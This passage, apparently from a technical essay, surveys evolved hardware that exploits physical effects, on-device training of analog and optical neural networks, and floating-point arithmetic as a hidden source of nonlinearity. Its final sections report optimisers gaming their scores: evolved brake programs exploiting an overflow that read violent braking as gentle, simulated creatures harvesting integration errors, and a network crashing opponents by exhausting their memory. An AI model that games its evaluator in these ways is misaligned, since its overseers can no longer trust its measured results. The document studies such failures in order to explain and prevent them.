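The reloaded circuit oscillated only if the PC set the switches in the original order, even though a different order produced the same final arrangement. The bit string that described the circuit was therefore incomplete, because it left out this order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit needed some initial condition, such as a charge, that only the original sequence left behind. If so, disconnecting the soldering iron may have knocked the circuit out of a state it could not return to by itself.

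Jason Lohn, who led research on evolvable systems at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon that researchers sometimes powered a circuit through a faulty wire by mistake, and that many of the most promising circuits often stopped working once the wire was repaired.

Bird and Layzell conclude that this kind of evolution may exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour", anywhere in the surroundings. They compare the resulting circuits to organisms that specialize in an unchanging habitat and do badly elsewhere. They write that constraining the search would make circuits easier to understand but would give up the possible advantages of unconventional designs, including the ability to evolve a new kind of sensor.

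### The argument against simulation

Bird and Layzell call a sensor novel if it responds to something in the environment that its owner had not used before. In nature, such sensors evolve from existing parts. Two of the three bones in the mammalian middle ear were once part of the jaw, and the third descends from a bone that supported the gills of fish and later their jaws. The biologist François Jacob called this process tinkering, in contrast to the work of an engineer, who starts from a plan and assigns each part a function.

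Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation cannot work this way. The programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes each sensor's state, and includes only the stimuli that seem relevant because simulating everything would be too slow. This fixes the possible interactions between device and environment before the search begins. A programmer simulating ten transistors, for example, would not have included the emissions of the PC running the simulation.

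Bird and Layzell argue that even if a sensor is new to the simulated creature that evolves it, the creature has only chosen from a finite list that the programmer drew up. The real world has no such list, and a stimulus is set apart from infinitely many others only when a device exists that uses it. To develop novel sensors, they say, a device must be in the physical world, and its parts must have no fixed function and be sensitive to many kinds of disturbance.

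### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier device that met these conditions, which the British cybernetics researcher Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. He placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current between them. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it tended to carry more current and keep growing, while threads that carried no current dissolved.

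Because the total current was limited, the threads competed for it. Pask rewarded the dish by increasing the current, which allowed more growth but did not specify its form. The dish also had a simple kind of memory, in that if Pask changed the distribution of current and later restored it, the threads tended to regrow in their earlier pattern.

Bird and Di Paolo (2008), in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe how the ear began, based on the recollections of Pask's collaborator Stafford Beer. One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and Beer wondered whether the threads could learn to respond to sound. They hung a microphone out of a window to pick up the dawn traffic in Baker Street, and Pask, watching the dish, announced that it was growing an ear. In later experiments, a dish learned to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

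Pask told a conference in 1959 that this training took about half a day. In *The Natural History of Networks* (1960), he describes the ear as a gap in a thread, with fibrils in the gap that resonate with the sound, but says he can offer nothing more detailed than this "qualitative assertion". Bird and Di Paolo found no clear record of the experimental details and knew of no independent replication. Bird later grew metal filaments in a project with the artist Andy Webster. The blog page *Roots* (2007) documents that project but does not report a trained ear.

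The ear is also a weaker example of a novel sensor than the radio. Pask and Beer chose sound as the stimulus and rewarded the dish for responding to it, so at most the dish developed its own way of sensing sound. In the radio experiment, nobody chose radio waves or wanted the circuits to respond to them. Beer's story also leaves out how the microphone's signal reached the dish. If he and Pask wired the microphone to the electrodes, they supplied the sensor themselves.

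### What a richer simulation would need

To reproduce the radio, a simulation would have to include the waves from the PCs, the shape of the tracks on the board, and the small leakage through every open switch. For the other circuits, it would need the oscilloscope, disturbances in the mains supply, and the charge left behind as each switch changed. A simulation can include only the effects someone has thought of. Adding one resistor was enough to make the oscilloscope circuit work in simulation, but Layzell knew to add it only because he had seen the real circuit fail. The researchers included every stray capacitance they expected in their simulation of the 25 kHz oscillators and still missed something.

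That is a strong practical argument against relying on simulation. Bird and Layzell sometimes make the stronger claim that only physical systems can ever construct novel sensors as nature does, which is harder to defend. Suppose a simulation calculated the electric and magnetic fields around every wire from the basic laws of electromagnetism. Its programmer would not have to list aerials among the possible sensors, because those laws already imply that a long track can act as one. A search could then find a receiver the programmer had never imagined. It could find a sensor for heat or vibration only if the simulation covered those too, so the programmer's choices would still limit the search, but much less than a list of sensors would.

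At the 1959 conference, Pask accepted that a computer model could be equivalent to his dish, but only if it had an indefinitely large supply of components with defined functions.

Computing time is the more immediate obstacle. A test on Layzell's board took about 8 milliseconds. The simulator that reproduced the four-chip tone circuit ran more than 60,000 times slower than the chip, even without calculating any fields, and at that rate each test would take eight minutes. A search of 3,000 generations with 50 circuits in each, the population size in Layzell's early trials, would take more than two years to simulate on one computer, compared with about 20 minutes on the board.

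## Neural networks trained on one particular analog device

Thompson's tone circuit came to depend on its chip because the search scored every candidate on that chip. Engineers who build neural networks from analog parts expect the same dependence, and many deliberately train a network on the device that will run it.

Engineers use analog parts in neural networks mainly to save energy. Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying a list of inputs by a table of weights, the parameters that set the strength of each connection. A digital chip uses much of its energy moving those weights in and out of memory. An analog crossbar does the multiplication where the weights are stored. It is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing, and each cell's conductance (how easily it passes current) represents one weight. Voltages on the rows represent the inputs. Each cell passes a current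 equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up in the shared wire to give the weighted sum. Other devices do similar computations with light.

### Why weights from a simulation lose accuracy

The simplest approach is to train the network on an ordinary computer, using an ideal description of the chip, and then copy the weights to the chip. But real cells differ slightly from one another because manufacturing is imperfect, which engineers call device mismatch. Their conductances drift after programming, and read noise makes the same cell give slightly different results each time. Signals also leak between neighboring wires. Programming usually involves writing a weight, reading it back and correcting it. *Hardware-Aware Model Design and Training of Silicon-based Analog Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an error in reading therefore becomes an error in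 the weight.

*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* estimates the combined effect using a detailed computer model of a crossbar. A small image classifier had an error rate of 5.8 percent in ordinary arithmetic. On the modeled crossbar, its error rate was 12.3 percent one second after its weights were loaded, 13.6 percent after a day and 18.5 percent after a year.

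Optical devices can be even more delicate. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) built a network from a small display and a light modulator. Turning one by one degree relative to the other cut the network's accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, from 98 to 43 percent.

### Putting the chip in the training loop

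One remedy is to run the real chip during training and correct the errors it makes. Much of the early work used BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University whose circuits imitate nerve cells. Each artificial neuron collects charge on a capacitor, leaks some of it, and sends out a pulse when its voltage crosses a threshold. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) describes a small digit classifier that scored 97 percent in software but 72 percent when transferred to the first-generation hardware. Further training with the hardware in the loop raised the score to 95 percent.

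Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, used the same approach on BrainScaleS-2. The chip processes a batch of inputs while converters record its neurons' voltages and pulses. An ordinary computer inserts these recordings into an approximate software model of the network, uses backpropagation to compute new weights, and writes them to the chip. The neurons in the software model are identical, but the recordings contain the effects of differences between the chip's neurons, so training corrects for those differences. On reduced MNIST images the chip reached 97.2 percent accuracy, compared with 97.5 percent for the same network in software.

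To find the limits of this correction, Cramer and colleagues gave each neuron its own time constants and threshold, drawn at random around the intended values, without adjusting the software model. Accuracy hardly changed until the spread exceeded 30 percent, well beyond the mismatch they expected from such chips.

The chip's imperfections may have helped in one case. On a set of spoken digits, the chip scored 76.2 percent and the software version 71.2 percent. Cramer and colleagues suspected that electrical noise in the chip had kept the network from memorizing its training examples. When they added artificial variation to the training data, the chip scored 80.6 percent and the software version 79.9 percent, and this smaller gap supports their explanation.

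### Physics-aware training

Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, extended the approach to devices such as a vibrating metal plate, which, unlike BrainScaleS, do not resemble the network in the software. They treat the device as a function f_p(x, θ), where x is the input and θ is the settings that the training program can adjust. They also need a differentiable digital model of the device, f_m. For most of their devices, this was an ordinary neural network trained on recorded inputs and outputs.

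Each round of physics-aware training has four steps:

1. The device processes the input, y = f_p(x, θ). In a network of several layers, y becomes the next layer's input.
2. The computer compares the final measured output with the desired one and calculates the error.
3. It carries the error backward through the digital model. If g_y is the slope of the error with respect to a layer's output, the slopes for its input and settings are g_x = (∂f_m/∂x)ᵀ g_y and g_θ = (∂f_m/∂θ)ᵀ g_y, calculated at the inputs the device really received.
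4. It changes the settings to θ − η g_θ, averaged over a batch of examples, where η is the step size.

The forward pass therefore uses the real device, and the model is used only to estimate which way to adjust the settings. The estimate can be rough, because in principle the training works as long as the estimated slope is within 90 degrees of the true direction. Measuring the slopes on the device alone would require a separate trial for every setting, which is impractical for a large network.

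In training by simulation, the model also has to predict the outputs, and small errors build up from layer to layer. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, gives a toy example in which the device computes 2x^1.1 and the model computes 2.01x^1.1. The model's error is 0.5 percent after one layer, 3 percent after five and 30 percent after twenty. Errors also accumulate during training, because each step starts from settings that the previous one got slightly wrong.

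The main experiment sent laser pulses through a crystal that converts infrared light to blue. Part of the infrared spectrum carried the data, another part carried the adjustable settings, and the blue spectrum was the output. Five such layers learned to identify seven spoken vowels with 93 percent accuracy. Settings trained in simulation reached only about 40 percent on the same apparatus, even though the digital model included the device's noise and typically predicted each part of the output to within 1 to 2 percent. The test set had only 49 vowels, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Because the task was easy enough for a simple linear program to solve almost perfectly, the experiment supports the training method but isn't evidence that the crystal is a good computer.

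The group also trained three devices on MNIST. The metal plate, shaken by a varying force, reached 87 percent accuracy. When the researchers bypassed the plate and kept only the digital steps around it, accuracy was 10 percent, the same as guessing. A transistor circuit reached 93 percent. A hybrid of digital layers and the laser apparatus reached 97 percent, compared with about 90 percent for the digital layers alone.

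Like intrinsic evolution, this method scores the hardware's real behavior, but it uses the digital model to guide the search, whereas Thompson's program had to rely on random changes.

### Moving a trained network to a second device

In *Physical neural networks using sharpness-aware training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) simulated moving a trained network from its training device to other copies of that device, each with its own random manufacturing errors. The network ended in a mesh of interferometers, which split beams of light, delay them by adjustable amounts and recombine them. With dual-adaptive training, a variant of physics-aware training that also learns a model of the device's errors, the network scored 94.6 percent on MNIST on its training device and 58.6 percent on other copies with the same settings.

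Suppose manufacturing shifts a setting by e₁ on the first chip, and training cancels this by adding −e₁. On a second chip, whose own shift is e₂, the setting is then off by e₂ − e₁. If the two shifts are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the average squared error on the second chip is 2σ², twice what it would have been without the correction. *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (Bashir, Behera and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for photonic chips, showing that compensating for one chip's errors raises the expected loss on others.

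Training on a chip does not always have this effect. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) examines networks for chips made of memristors, resistors whose resistance can be reset electrically. Networks trained in ordinary floating point lost much of their accuracy when transferred to another chip. The image classifier VGG-8, whose training took the memristor hardware's limitations into account, lost less than 2 percent. Repeated programming probably exposed the network to many different errors during training, so it learned to tolerate errors in general instead of canceling a fixed set.

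An experiment in *Inference with Artificial Neural Networks on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2020) suggests how much retraining a network might need on a new chip, although the researchers altered one BrainScaleS-2 chip instead of switching to another. They removed the chip's calibration, so the strength of the neurons' inputs varied by up to a factor of four. The network lost much of its accuracy, but one pass through the training data with the chip in the loop restored it to 96.07 percent, compared with 96.31 percent on the calibrated chip. Moving to a second chip would also change the pattern of mismatch, but a calibrated replacement should differ less from the original than the uncalibrated chip did.

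Recalibrating is the alternative to retraining, but *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) explains that precise calibration requires engineers to explore a large range of settings on each chip separately. The published version of the paper includes a test on three physical chips, which learned to play a simple game by reinforcement learning. The researchers tuned the learning procedure on each chip, then tried all nine combinations of chip and tuning, which worked about equally well. They transferred only the tuning between chips, and each chip learned its own weights from scratch in about 25 seconds.

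It may also be possible to measure what a trained device computes and reproduce it on another device. *Enabling Training of Neural Networks on Noisy Hardware* describes a simulation in which researchers fed 10,000 random inputs to an analog network and used the outputs to estimate the weights it was effectively applying. A second analog device loaded with these weights had the same test error as the first. This method copies the network's actual weights, while Xu and colleagues copied the control settings that had produced their network's weights. It works because a crossbar performs a known operation, matrix multiplication, whereas a vibrating plate has no table of weights to recover.

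### Training for every chip of a type

A manufacturer would prefer one set of weights that works on every chip it sells. Hardware-aware training aims for this by simulating imperfections while the network trains in software. In the simplest version, the program adds a small random number to each weight, or to the signals between layers, every time it runs the network. A solution that needs exact values scores badly on average, so training favors weights that can change a little without much harm. Thompson planned to score circuits on several chips at once for the same purpose, and here random numbers replace the extra chips.

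*Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) reports that networks usually do best when the noise in training matches the noise present in use. Many realistic noise models cannot be differentiated, so ordinary backpropagation through them is impossible. In *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware* (2025), Feng, Zhou and colleagues therefore apply such noise in the forward pass but not in the backward pass. This improved image classification by up to 5.3 percent over standard noise training.

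Xu and colleagues propose a method that does not require a noise model. Their sharpness-aware training minimizes

L(θ) + α ‖∂L/∂θ‖

where L is the usual error and the second term measures how quickly it changes when the settings change. In practice, the program takes a small step in the direction that raises the error fastest, calculates the slope there, and applies that slope to the original settings. The table gives their results for the simulated interferometer mesh, where a network without manufacturing errors would score 97.4 percent.

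| Training method | Device in the loop | Accuracy with manufacturing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backpropagation | No | 68.6% |
| Noise injection | No | 79.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | No | 92.3% |
| Physics-aware | Yes | 70.2% |
| Dual-adaptive | Yes | 94.6% |
| Sharpness-aware and physics-aware | Yes | 97.1% |

The paper's text states that sharpness-aware training without the device beats both of the older in-the-loop methods, but by these figures it came slightly behind dual-adaptive training. Its advantage is in transfer. The combined method in the last row still scored 95.2 percent on other simulated devices, while the dual-adaptive network fell to 58.6 percent. Physics-aware training did poorly here, even with the device in the loop, because its backward pass used an ideal mesh without errors, and the resulting slopes were too far from the true ones.

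The comparison is somewhat unfair to noise injection because Xu and colleagues chose a noise level that did not reduce the network's accuracy during training, and that level was far smaller than the manufacturing errors they then simulated. They report a similar ranking for a real chip made of tiny optical rings, after training on a model that treated every ring as identical. When the chip was two degrees Celsius cooler than when it was characterized, accuracy was 52 percent with ordinary training, 73 percent with noise injection and 91 percent with sharpness-aware training.

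Engineers can also combine the two strategies. *Edge AI without Compromise* (2021) describes a memristor chip whose network the researchers first trained with injected noise. They then programmed the chip one layer at a time, measured each layer's output, and retrained the remaining layers to fit. The second stage raised accuracy by 1.99 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. *Photonic online learning* recommends a similar sequence for optical chips with slow controls, because most of the training happens in software, but notes the overhead of a second training procedure.

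### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton argued that dependence on a single device might be worth accepting. An ordinary program or set of weights can run on any suitable computer, so it survives the loss of the machine, and Hinton calls such computation immortal. If a network instead learns to use the particular properties of one device, its weights are useless elsewhere. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton calling this kind of computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware".

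Hinton expected this approach to greatly reduce energy use and manufacturing costs. Digital chips use energy to keep every signal clearly at 0 or 1, and manufacturers spend money making every chip behave alike. A network that learns to use the particular device it runs on doesn't need such clean signals or identical hardware. However, what it has learned can't be copied directly to another device. Each new device has to be trained separately, perhaps by imitating the outputs of an older one, a technique called distillation.

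Mortal computation also needs a suitable learning algorithm. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) explains that backpropagation requires perfect knowledge of the forward computation to calculate exact gradients, and this knowledge is unavailable for such a device. Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses good data, such as an image with its correct label, and the other uses bad data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond more strongly to the good data and more weakly to the bad, so no error signal has to travel back through the other layers.

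The review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes optical, acoustic and microwave networks trained with such methods. Momeni and colleagues think it is far from clear that these methods can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

The transfer experiments suggest that mortality is a matter of degree. The BrainScaleS-2 network recovered from the loss of calibration after only one pass through its training data, so most of what it had learned was still useful. The simulated crossbar lost nothing once researchers had measured its weights. Hinton's description fits best where a device performs no standard operation and has no accurate model.

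### Results from 2025 and 2026

According to Momeni and colleagues, an ideal training method would need no mathematical model of the device, would save time and energy compared with digital training, and would tolerate noise, drift and differences between copies of the device, or at least correct for them with little overhead. They found no method that fully met any of these requirements. They cite an estimate that optical hardware could run large language models with about a hundredth of the energy used by the best digital hardware of 2023, but they say physical networks are still far from competitive.

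In recent work, networks still need to be adapted to each device. In *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* (2025), researchers trained an optical chip directly because weights from a simulation performed much worse on it. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026), a review, advises training or at least fine-tuning a network on the system that will run it, and recalibrating it periodically if the weights drift.

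Some results suggest that training on the particular device is not always necessary. *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026) compares about 35,000 measurements of analog connections with the simulation used to train them, and 90 percent had a mean squared error below 8 × 10⁻⁵. An accurate model can evidently be enough when the components are well understood. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) avoids retraining by applying rotations to the numbers that enter and leave the analog arrays, which adds less than 1 percent more operations. On simulated phase-change memory with 6-bit converters, an image classifier scored 82.2 percent with this method and 44.1 percent without it, compared with 84.6 percent in floating point.

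Bashir and colleagues instead average the error over many simulated chips during training, which produces one set of parameters for use on chips not included in the training. The guarantee covers only chips whose manufacturing errors have the same statistical distribution, so a change in the manufacturing process could invalidate it. There is also no general rule yet for when such training will succeed. According to *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training* (2026), most methods target particular hardware effects with ad hoc noise models, and so provide little information about which distortions a network can learn to overcome.

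## Programs that compute with rounding, underflow and overflow

Digital chips avoid most of the mismatch and drift of analog ones, but their arithmetic differs from real-number arithmetic, and a search can exploit the difference. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, Jakob Foerster used a search this way to train a neural network that was, in theory, too simple for its task.

### Why linear layers should collapse into one

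Most neural networks alternate linear layers with nonlinear activation functions. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative number in the layer's output with zero.

Networks need the bend because linear layers alone are no more powerful than a single one. If the first layer computes W₁x + b₁, and the second multiplies this by W₂ and adds b₂, the result is

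W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

This is a single linear layer with weights W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂. The same step works for any number of layers.

The argument relies on the ordinary rules of algebra, which float32 breaks near 10⁻³⁸, the bottom of its normal range. Software that does not keep subnormal numbers turns smaller results into zero. OpenAI's post writes min for the smallest normal number and sets a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min. In exact arithmetic, (a + b)c and ac + bc both equal 0.9. In the post's calculation, a and b round to zero before the addition, so (a + b)c = 0. Multiplying by c first gives 0.4 and 0.5, so ac + bc = 0.9.

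The example is slightly imprecise, because a machine that had already stored a and b as zero would get 0 whether it added or multiplied first. But the distributive law also fails for numbers the machine can store. With a = 1.5 min, b = −min and c = 1/min, the sum a + b is 0.5 min, which becomes zero, so (a + b)c = 0. Multiplying first gives ac + bc = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

The post also says that the gap between zero and min is 2²⁰ times the gap between min and the next number up. The correct factor is 2²³, because float32 has 23 fraction bits, but the error doesn't affect the experiment.

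### An activation function that nobody wrote

Foerster's network classified the handwritten digits of MNIST. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, two layers of 512 units, ten outputs and no activation function, with about 670,000 trainable parameters. The published code divides the first layer's result by 2¹²⁵, computes the second layer at that scale, and multiplies the final result by 2¹²⁵. The division and multiplication would cancel in exact arithmetic, but in float32 the division brings the values close to 2⁻¹²⁶, the smallest positive normal number.

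The network ran in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication routines kept subnormal numbers by default, but TensorFlow built its own operations with them switched off. A tiny value could therefore survive a matrix multiplication, only for the next division or bias addition to replace it with zero. Since 2⁻¹²⁶ is half of 2⁻¹²⁵, the code implies a simple rule. In units of 2⁻¹²⁵, each layer applies the function

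D(u) = 0 if |u| < ½, and D(u) = u otherwise.

D serves as an activation function because a unit outputs zero until the absolute value of its total reaches ½. Stacked layers can then compute features that no single linear layer could.

Backpropagation cannot find such features, because the code it differentiates contains no D and describes a purely linear network. Evolution strategies can, because they estimate the slope from the scores of finished runs. A standard form is

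slope ≈ (1/nσ) Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ,

where θ is the list of parameters, the εᵢ are n random lists of the same length, σ sets the size of the changes and F is the score of a run on the machine, with the threshold in effect.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 94% | 92% |
| Evolution strategies, with tiny activations | over 99% | 96.7% |

The training accuracy is the better evidence that the network had stopped being linear. Evolution strategies usually train less efficiently than backpropagation, so they are unlikely to have found a purely linear solution that was five points more accurate. However, the comparison changed both the training method and the scale of the numbers. A run using evolution strategies with numbers at an ordinary scale would have separated the two effects, but the post doesn't include one.

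It also does not report running the trained network with subnormal numbers kept, but the code allows a prediction. Subnormal float32 numbers are 2⁻¹⁴⁹ apart, which is 2⁻²⁴ in the network's units of 2⁻¹²⁵, so rounding would move a value by at most 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003. A value of 0.3, which TensorFlow turned into zero, would remain 0.3 to about seven digits. D(u) would then be almost exactly u, and the three layers would act almost as one. The network could hardly do better than the 92 percent that the linear version reached on test images, and it would probably do much worse, because the search chose the weights with the threshold in place. If this inference is right, changing one compiler option would break the network without producing an error message.

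The network did its intended task using a real numerical effect, so this was not reward hacking. Foerster also deliberately made the effect available by choosing the factor 2¹²⁵. Ordinary networks have little need for float32 values near 10⁻³⁸, so the experiment is weak evidence that normally trained networks would come to depend on underflow. The risk is greater in float16, which has a much narrower range.

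### Rounding at ordinary scales

Rounding can make a linear network nonlinear even without underflow. In exact arithmetic, the function f(x) = (x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ returns x. But just above 2²⁴, float32 can represent only even whole numbers, so f(1) = 0, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 4. If f were linear, f(3) would equal f(1) + f(2), which is 2. In float32, f is a step function, and keeping subnormal numbers doesn't change that.

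The blog post *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* describes a project by the programmer Tom 7, "GradIEEEnt half decent", which trained networks that use this kind of rounding in place of an activation function. (The post says that floating-point multiplication is also sensitive to the order of two factors. It isn't: a × b and b × a always round to the same number, and only the grouping of three or more factors matters.)

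### What floating-point networks can express

The classical universal approximation theorem says that a neural network with a suitable activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Its proof assumes exact real numbers. Over the last few years, mathematicians have worked out what remains true when a network rounds after every operation. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) gave the first universal approximation results of this kind, for two simple activation functions.

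The real-number proofs don't automatically carry over to floating-point arithmetic. One of them uses a small network that computes the smaller of two positive numbers, x and y, as (x + y − |x − y|)/2. If x = 1 and y = 2⁻³⁰, float32 rounds both x + y and x − y to 1, so the network outputs 0 instead of 2⁻³⁰.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved a result that is in some ways stronger than the classical one. Take any function f of d numbers between −1 and 1, whether or not it is continuous, and any activation function that meets some mild conditions. Then there is a floating-point network ν such that

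ν(x) = rnd(f(x)) for every floating-point input x in that range,

where rnd rounds to the nearest floating-point number. The network matches the rounded function exactly, with no remaining error. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and most other common activation functions qualify. So does the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged, although over the real numbers a network with that activation is just a linear layer. The theorem assumes that the machine keeps subnormal numbers, so the nonlinearity comes from rounding and not from the underflow Foerster used.

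An exact match is possible because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs (float32 has about 2.1 billion numbers between −1 and 1). The proof starts with a detector for a threshold z, a chain of layers that uses rounding errors to map every input up to z to one number and every input above z to another. Combining such detectors gives a network that recognizes any chosen set of inputs. The final network goes through the possible output values in increasing order and, for each one that f(x) reaches, adds the gap between it and the previous value. Hwang and colleagues choose the weights so that the rounded sum equals the target exactly.

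A network with the identity activation performs only additions and multiplications. Hwang and colleagues extended the proof to programs that use only these two operations and fixed constants, with no loops or branches. They showed that such a program can reproduce any floating-point program that always halts, provided its inputs are finite and its outputs are numbers or infinities.

They were mainly interested in robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change a network's answer. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, ordinary networks exceed 99 percent accuracy, while the best networks with provable robustness stay below 63 percent. The theorem also covers the standard method of proving robustness, which tracks the range of values each unit can take. So neither robustness nor floating-point arithmetic limits what a network can in principle represent, and the accuracy gap must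 have another cause.

The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a network. Its construction is close to a lookup table, and a 784-pixel image has so many possible float32 inputs that nobody could build the general version. But the result means that one cannot bound what a network computes by reading its formula as ordinary algebra, because a formula that is linear in exact arithmetic may compute anything on a real machine.

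Hwang and colleagues assumed that the machine adds from left to right and rounds each activation function perfectly, but GPUs do neither reliably. In *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) removed both assumptions by allowing any order of addition and activation functions that are off by a few units in the last digit. A network can then represent every function only if its first layer can give any two different inputs different outputs, since no later layer can separate inputs that have become identical. A slightly stronger version of this condition is sufficient, given some mild requirements on the activation function. Sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and GELU are among the functions with implementations that pass, while a perfectly rounded cosine fails in several number formats.

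Park and colleagues first fix the order of addition, then show that a suitable network exists for that order. Their result does not guarantee that the same weights give the same answers under a different order.

### An overflow in a simulated aircraft brake

An overflow misled an evolutionary search in the late 1990s. Robert Feldt, at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, was evolving control programs for a system that stops aircraft on a runway. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes the task. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program updates the brake pressure for every 10 meters of cable. It must stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes, arriving at 30 to 100 meters per second, within 335 meters. It must do so without exceeding 360 kilonewtons of force on the cable or 2.8 g of deceleration for the pilot, and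 without overloading the aircraft's structure. A simulator calculated each landing in steps of 62.5 milliseconds and assigned penalties, so a perfect program would score zero.

Lehman and colleagues, who include Feldt, report that early in the project the search produced nearly perfect programs almost at once, even for heavy bombers, although Feldt had expected it to take many generations. The programs braked so violently that the simulator's value for the force on the hook became too large to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a perfectly gentle landing, when in reality the braking would have torn the aircraft apart.

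The anecdote's heading calls this a floating-point overflow, but a floating-point number that overflows normally becomes infinity, which should have earned the worst possible score. Rolling over to zero is typical of whole numbers with a fixed number of digits, as when a car's odometer passes 999,999. Either the force calculation used whole numbers somewhere, or the story lost a detail in the twenty years before its publication. The anecdote also doesn't explain how an aircraft stopped under zero force. Presumably the false value affected the check on the hook, not the calculation of the aircraft's motion.

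Feldt's published results show no sign of the loophole. Feldt tested each of 80 evolved programs on 10,000 simulated landings. The best program failed 392 and the worst failed 3,609. Feldt warns in the paper that the evaluation environment must be free of errors, because every program depends on it, which makes it "a single point of failure".

Feldt (1999), in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, proposed using evolved programs to question a specification before anyone builds the real system. None of 400 programs exceeded the cable's limit, which suggested that a cheaper cable might be enough. Failures involving the hook clustered near the few combinations of mass and speed for which the requirements stated a limit, so Feldt asked whether the client wanted limits only at those points. Feldt also cautioned that evolved programs may fail for reasons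 that would not trouble a human programmer. Lehman and colleagues credit this work with helping to start search-based software engineering, which includes using evolution to find bugs.

### Creatures that found free energy

Other searches exploited simulators whose arithmetic worked properly. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. Some of the swimmers reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. According to Lehman and colleagues, they exploited the simulator's use of the Euler method, which advances time in steps and treats speed and acceleration as constant during each step.

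A weight on a spring shows where the extra energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity and −ω²x its acceleration, where ω is larger for faster oscillations. One Euler step changes x to x + vΔt and v to v − ω²xΔt. The energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and putting in the new values gives

new energy = (1 + ω²Δt²) × old energy.

The weight gains energy at every step, although a real one would gain none. If ωΔt = 0.01, the energy grows by about 1 percent over 100 steps. If the oscillation is ten times as fast, the energy grows by about 170 percent over the same number of steps. Sims's creatures were more complicated than a spring, but the calculation explains why fast twitching could give them so much energy. The gain occurs even in exact arithmetic, so using more digits would not have prevented it.

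Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different fault. When two of a creature's corners touched in a certain way, the collision code threw it into the air. After these faults were fixed, the creatures evolved other ways to move that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. In one long time step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator registered a collision, and the simulator then pushed them out with a strong upward force. The robots used this free energy to vibrate across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum robot size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

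William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy formula allowed. After they corrected the formula, the search found another arrangement that broke a physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

These faults need different repairs from Feldt's. A wider number format or a range check would have stopped the overflow, but Sims needed a better method of integration, and the physicists needed a better formula. Rerunning a suspicious solution can help distinguish arithmetic faults from the others. If its score changes sharply when the simulator uses more digits, the arithmetic is probably involved. If halving the time step changes the score, the solution probably depends on how the simulator advances time. Neither test will detect a law of physics that the simulator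 leaves out.

One case in the collection exploited the limited memory of real computers. In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. An evolved network won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed.

In all these simulations except the board game, the flaw was in the program that measured success, whereas Foerster's network and Thompson's tone circuit both did their tasks.

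### Making the simulator unreliable on purpose

Repairing faults one at a time fixes only those that someone has noticed. Nick Jakobi, a roboticist who worked with the Sussex group, proposed designing a simulator so that the search could not benefit from its errors. *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error* (Jakobi, Husbands and Smith, 1998) summarizes the method.

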